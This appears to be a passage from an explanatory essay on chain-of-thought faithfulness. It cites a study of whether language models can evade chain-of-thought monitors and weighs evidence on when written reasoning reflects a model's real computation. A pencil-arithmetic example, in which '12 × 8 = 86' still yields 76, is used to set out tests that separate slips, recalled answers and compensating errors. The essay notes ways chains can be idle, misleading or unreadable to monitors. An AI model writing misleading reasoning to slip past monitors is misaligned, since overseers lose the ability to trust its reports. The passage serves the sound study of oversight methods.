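A model can follow a hint without writing out any work, so its chain of thought can contain almost anything. *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons, Jenner and colleagues, 2025) examines tasks that a model cannot do without writing out its work. The intermediate results of these tasks have to appear in the text, where a reader has a chance to find them.

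The question-only control shows whether a model needs a chain to solve a problem. Garcia's smallest Qwen model needed one for grade-school problems, but most current models don't need one for the pencil problem. The necessity argument therefore doesn't establish that their chains show how they got 76.

If a model usually fails a problem without a chain of thought, it is less likely to have memorised the answer. A correct answer after a wrong line in the chain then suggests that the model used information elsewhere in the text, or that it was lucky.

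The argument has limits even when a model needs its chain. The small models trained on partly scrambled iGSM chains needed the scrambled text to solve longer problems, but nobody could read the values in it. A model can also need its chain without needing every step, so some steps can be idle or misleading. A chain that contains every intermediate result may still omit why the model chose its approach.

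Li and colleagues present evidence that seems to count more directly against the argument. Across 35 combinations of model and task, chains tended to raise accuracy more when the internal signal and the text agreed less (correlation −0.42). The researchers suggest that chains may be least informative about how the model forms its answer when they help most.

That correlation depends on a single task, ProsQA, which requires planning a path through a network of facts. Without ProsQA, it is +0.09. Accuracy on ProsQA was near zero without a chain and above 94% with one, yet in the example with more than 30 further steps, the model seemed to have the correct answer by the end of the first step. If it did, it should not have needed the rest of the chain. Either the first step was nearly enough to produce the answer, or accuracy without a chain was low for another reason, such as the format of the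 answers, or the internal signal does not mean that the model was ready to answer. The correlation therefore doesn't refute the necessity argument. Timing is also a narrow measure, since an early step can be necessary and informative even if the model states its answer much later.

### What each explanation predicts for variant A

For variant A, the question is where the 76 came from. There are at least three possible explanations:

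- Written slip: the model worked with 96 but wrote 86.
- Recalled answer: the model already had 76 and wrote steps that end there.
- Compensating error: the model really worked with 86 and then made a subtraction error that happened to cancel the first.

The table lists what each explanation predicts for four tests. These predictions are not experimental results. An asterisk marks a result that fits more than one explanation.

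| Test | Written slip | Recalled answer | Compensating error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for the answer with no chain | 76, if the model can do both sums unaided* | 76* | 76 or a wrong answer* |
| Keep "12 × 8 = 86" and sample new continuations | Mostly 76* | Mostly 76* | Mostly 66 |
| Sample many complete chains | Mostly 76*, with 96 in nearly all of them | Mostly 76*, with varied and often wrong steps | More answers of 66 than 76 among chains that contain 86 |
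| Probe the internal activity | 96 present as the model writes 86 | 76 present before the first step* | 86 present without 96, and 76 only at the subtraction |

The direct-answer probe is informative mainly when the model rarely gives 76 without a chain, because it then probably hadn't memorised the answer. If the model does give 76, it may have memorised the answer or calculated it, and even a model that can do the sum unaided may make two errors when it writes the steps.

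In the continuation test, the experimenter has to sample several continuations, because a model that always chose its most probable next token would reproduce the original chain. Frequent answers of 66 would point to a compensating error, which also requires a coincidence. Suppose the model gets 86 − 20 wrong 1% of the time, and a tenth of those errors are exactly ten too high. Only one in a thousand chains that contain 86 would reach 76 by chance. If the model reaches 76 in a third of the samples, something other than chance is responsible.

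Neither test separates a slip from a recalled answer when the model keeps giving 76. Repeated sampling works better because the steps should differ between the two cases. A model that knows how to multiply 12 by 8 should usually write 96. One that relies on a remembered answer depends less on getting the product right, although it may well know the product too.

Changing the question helps more. Suppose the experimenter keeps "12 × 8 = 86" but changes the number of returned pencils from 20 to 30. A model that wrote 86 by mistake but works with 96 should answer 66, one that works with 86 should answer 56, and one that has memorised the original answer may still give 76. A model that calculates the whole answer in advance would also give 66, so the test can distinguish memorisation from the other two cases that give 66, but can't tell those two apart. Memorisation is the case that matters for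 how the model will perform on new problems.

The internal probe comes closest to observing the computation, but its results also need careful interpretation. A model that computed both sums quickly might have 76 available before the first step, just like a model that remembered it. Finding 96 also doesn't show that the model used it. To test that, the experimenter would have to remove the 96 and see whether the answer changed.

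Li and colleagues tried this kind of removal on final answers. It changed whether the answer was correct in 0% to 55% of cases, depending on the model, task and layer, though the 55% figure comes from only 20 problems. In some published examples, the model began to repeat fragments of the answer word. An answer may therefore change because the removal damaged the model's ability to write the word, not because the model had relied on a stored conclusion.

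The table has no column for the no-record reading, because that reading concerns what the text means, not where 76 came from. An experimenter could test it by replacing 86 with an unrelated word. If the model still answered 76, it would not have been using 86 as a number, but a model that already had 96 or 76 available would also answer 76. If different wrong numbers led to correspondingly wrong answers, the no-record reading would be hard to defend for that step.

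Someone who has only the text of variant A can't run any of these tests. An outside evaluator of a commercial model can usually ask for a direct answer, but often can't see the full chain, make the model continue from an edited chain, or probe the model's internal activity. The direct answer would most likely be 76, which fits all three explanations.
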